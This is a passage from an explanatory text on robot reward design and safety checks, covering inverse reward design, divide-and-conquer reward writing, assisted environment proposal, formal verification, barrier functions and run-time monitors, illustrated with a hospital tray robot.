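People who saw the score still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also had software learn the reward. A count of agreeing pairs jumps when a pair changes order, which gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow. They replaced it with a smooth version and minimised

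$$L = 1 - \text{average of } y\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2)]\big)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so each pair contributes almost 1 if the reward clearly matches the person's preference and almost −1 if it clearly contradicts it. A larger α brings the result closer to the plain count.

The standard way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model makes large changes to the weights whenever a person's answer strongly contradicts the reward. The new method reduces the effect of such answers, so a few mistaken ones do less damage. The benefit was clearest in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the software learned from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. The resulting drivers averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for the standard method and 276.0 for the game's existing reward. On three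 simpler tasks, the new method did better on average, but the differences were not significant.

This tolerance can also hide a fault in the reward. Suppose nurses always reject runs that pass beds at high speed, but the reward has no feature for beds. No choice of weights fits those answers, so the algorithm treats them like mistakes and fits the rest. Muslimani and colleagues mention missing features as one source of answers that a reward can't fit. A designer should therefore read the unexplained answers before dismissing them as noise.

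### The written reward as evidence

A ranking covers only the runs in it, and a robot will eventually meet a situation that neither the designer nor the nurse imagined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one rather than as its definition. This evidence is strong for the environments where the designer tested the reward and weak elsewhere.

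In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. The method has four steps:

1. The robot calculates how it would behave on the test maps under the written reward, *w̃*. It records the average features of that behaviour, φ̃, such as the number of squares of each terrain.
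2. For each candidate true reward *w*, it calculates how likely a designer who wanted *w* would have been to write *w̃*. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards whose behaviour on the test maps scores well under the true one.
3. It combines this with the prior probability of each candidate to get a posterior distribution.
4. It draws a sample of candidates from the posterior and chooses the route that does best under the least favourable of them.

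The posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

*M̃* stands for the test maps, and β expresses how reliable the designer is. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without this sum, a candidate could gain probability just by giving every behaviour a high score.

The test maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and a candidate's weight for lava has no effect on the fraction. After step 3, the robot has learned a good deal about the weights for dirt and grass but nothing about the weight for lava.

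For example, suppose reaching the target earns 20 points and each square on the route subtracts 1 point. The direct route has 10 squares, two of them lava, and a detour has 14 squares, all dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible extra rewards per lava square: −10, 0 and +10.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
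| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The designer's reward contains nothing about lava, so a robot that takes it literally compares 10 with 6 and drives through. A robot that averages over the candidates does the same. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. The drawback, shown in the fourth column, is that this robot would also go round unfamiliar squares that turned out to be gold.

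On simulated maps, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that maximized the reward as written, even when the robots had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The method did less well when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. If the classifier mistakes a lava square for a target, the square no longer looks unfamiliar when the robot applies the reward.

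The method would also detect the ambiguity in the ward with beds along the right-hand wall. A designer who penalises the right-hand side, and tests the reward only in that ward, may have meant to penalise the beds. In a ward with the beds on the left, each side is penalised under one of the two interpretations, so caution can't determine which side the robot should use, and it would have to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to using the posterior well.

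Inverse reward design does not help with mistakes already present during testing. If the tray robot crowds visitors in the designer's test corridor, the method treats this as evidence that crowding is acceptable. It also assumes that designers' errors are random. P25's error was not random, because most participants in that study set their numbers by ranking states, as P25 did.

### One reward for each environment

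Designers often tune a single reward against several test environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They treat every one of these as evidence about a common true reward, and multiply the probabilities:

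$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

The tray robot's designer could first balance delay against closeness in a corridor full of visitors, then delay against speed beside beds in an empty ward. Together, the two rewards also imply a tradeoff between closeness and speed beside beds, which the designer never had to weigh directly.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who set reward weights for grid maps and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move around a table, a vase and a person, whose head and torso each had their own weight. Every participant used both methods. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the combined reward led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, measured under the true reward. Participants also found the separate rewards easier to write.

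Some of that gain could have come from the probability calculation rather than from dividing up the work. To check, the researchers applied a similar calculation to the rewards that people had tuned for all environments at once. This improved those rewards, but the separate rewards still led to significantly less regret.

Further experiments on grid maps showed when dividing the work helps most. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When each map contained only two, or all five, the two approaches did about equally well. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in all four cases.

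In all these experiments, the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, and participants only had to find weights that reproduced it. They didn't have to decide what the robot should do, so the results don't show whether working on one environment at a time helps people remember preferences they would otherwise forget.

### Searching for situations where the reward fails

A designer who has forgotten about beds may well also choose a test corridor without any. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that proposes test environments to the designer. The software keeps a posterior over true rewards, as in inverse reward design, and examines a random selection of possible environments. It proposes the one where a revised reward should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward, the same principle robots use to choose informative comparisons.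 The designer watches the behavior that the current reward produces there, corrects the reward, and receives another proposal.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones in the way. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution designed rewards over four rounds. The software chose the environments by expected information, at random, or by difficulty, measured by how close the other cars and the cones were. He and Dragan then counted violations of seven rules, against faults such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road, in environments the experts had not seen. Choosing by expected information led to the fewest violations.

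The environments that looked hardest were often not the most useful, because crowded scenes tended to repeat problems the experts had already dealt with. One informative proposal was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

Several of the proposals with the worst driving, as judged by experts, broke none of the seven rules. In some, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. He and Dragan also mention tailgating, which the rules would allow. A search for rule violations alone would have missed these cases, because whoever wrote the rules had not thought of them either.

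The method takes a lot of computation. For each proposal, the software had to solve 32,000 planning problems, one for each pairing of 500 candidate rewards with 64 environments. This took four minutes because it could plan more than 150 of the car's short trajectories per second. If each pairing needed an hour of reinforcement learning, one proposal would take more than three and a half years on a single machine. The software also can't propose anything that its generator leaves out. It could choose from about 274,000 layouts, but all of them had two cars and two cones, so it could never propose one with a cyclist. For the tray robot, the search could expose the missing rule about beds only if somebody had put beds into the simulator.

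### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification takes the specification as given and checks the controller against it. Manganaris and colleagues describe its goal as proving that every trajectory the controller produces from a given set of starting states satisfies the formula. Such a proof is a much stronger result than any number of successful test runs, but it depends on a model of the environment.

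Suppose the tray robot drives at 0.9 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.18 metres before it starts braking and 0.81 metres while braking, so it stops in about a metre. If it always reacts when a person is two metres ahead, it will keep the one-metre gap from any starting point in the corridor, including untested ones.

The calculation assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at one metre a second covers two metres in the two seconds the robot takes to stop. Reacting at four metres would allow for this, but the person can still close the gap by walking on after the robot has stopped. Braking cannot prevent that, so the designer has to add an assumption about how people move, and the proof holds only while people move that way.

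Engineers can turn such a calculation into a barrier function. With *v* for the robot's speed and *d* for the distance to a stationary person,

$$B = 1 + 0.2v + v^2 - d$$

is the required gap plus the stopping distance, minus the distance available. If *B* starts below zero and the controller never lets it rise above zero, the robot never comes too close. Barrier functions are one of several methods in the survey, which differ in what they can establish and what they cost:

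| Method | What it can establish | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | A wide range of temporal logic formulas hold in the model | Someone must divide the world into discrete states, and their number explodes |
| Reachability analysis | The robot reaches a goal or avoids a danger from every state in a set | Most versions need an accurate model, and one classical version becomes exponentially slower with each added state variable |
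| Certificates, such as barrier functions | The robot stays in a safe region or settles at a target | They cover few kinds of requirement, and a certificate that software has learned needs checking too |
| Falsification | A run that breaks the formula exists | Finding no such run proves nothing |
| Run-time monitoring | The current run is breaking the formula, or is about to | It gives no guarantee before the robot starts work |

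Many verification tools also work only for small or moderately deep neural networks. Robots increasingly use larger networks, such as transformers and diffusion models, which researchers have only begun to verify. Manganaris and colleagues expect the field to accept weaker guarantees, such as a high probability of safety over a short period, to get methods that work on real robots.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the controller satisfies the written formula. The survey gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station. Without another objective, the best behaviour is to stay there permanently, and a verifier would correctly certify a robot that did so. Similarly, a robot could be proved to satisfy the "until" version of the tray formula even if it races past beds and tips the tray onto the floor after it arrives.

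### Watching the robot at work

A run-time monitor checks the formula while the robot is working and can stop the robot so that a person can step in. It needs far less computation than a proof and doesn't depend on a complete model of the hospital. Some monitors also predict the next few seconds and raise an alarm before a violation. Stopping is not always safe, because a tray robot that halts in a doorway could block a patient's bed. The designer therefore also has to specify what the robot should do after an alarm.

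A monitor for the tray formula would react to a tilted tray or a person less than a metre away. It would not react if the robot sped past a bed 1.1 metres away, because the formula has no rule against that.

Monitors can also work without a formula, by detecting states unlike those in the training data, recognising known kinds of failure, or asking a vision-language model whether the robot is making progress. Researchers have used these methods on real robot arms. Such monitors can catch problems that nobody specified in advance, such as a robot responding wrongly to an unfamiliar trolley. But if a robot learned in training to race past beds, it will do so on every trip, and a detector of unusual behaviour won't flag it.

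### Independent checks and repeated mistakes

A check can find a missing requirement only if its standard of good behaviour comes from somewhere other than the faulty objective. For the tray robot and the beds, the methods compare as follows:

| Check | Where its standard comes from | Could it reveal the missing rule about beds? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the return in more test runs | The designer's reward | No |
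| A proof or monitor for the tray formula | The designer's formula | No |
| Inverse reward design | Doubt about anything absent from the tests | It may make the robot cautious, if the tests had no beds |
| Environment proposal | The designer's reaction to a new situation | Yes, if the simulator includes beds |
| The alignment coefficient | A nurse's ranking of runs | Yes, if the runs differ in speed beside beds |

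A check isn't independent just because a second person does it. Two teams that each program a monitor from the same formula will probably catch each other's programming errors, but neither monitor will check the beds. A colleague who reads the formula may not do much better, because readers tend to accept specifications that allow failures.

Conversely, designers can sometimes catch their own mistakes by ranking complete runs. P25 wrote a reward that made an agent drink forever, but would surely have ranked a run with no meals below one with many. Ranking runs draws on the same knowledge as choosing the four numbers in the reward, but doesn't require anyone to add up rewards over 200 steps. The designer's ranking is therefore useful even when no nurse is available, though it can't reflect a wish the designer never heard about.

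Operators have blind spots as well, and collecting more of the same kind of judgment doesn't remove them. The simulated care robot earned a high reward while pressing too hard on its patient's arm, and people watching a video could easily have missed the excess force. A force sensor with a limit based on what an arm can bear would have exposed the fault, because that limit depends on neither the reward nor the video.
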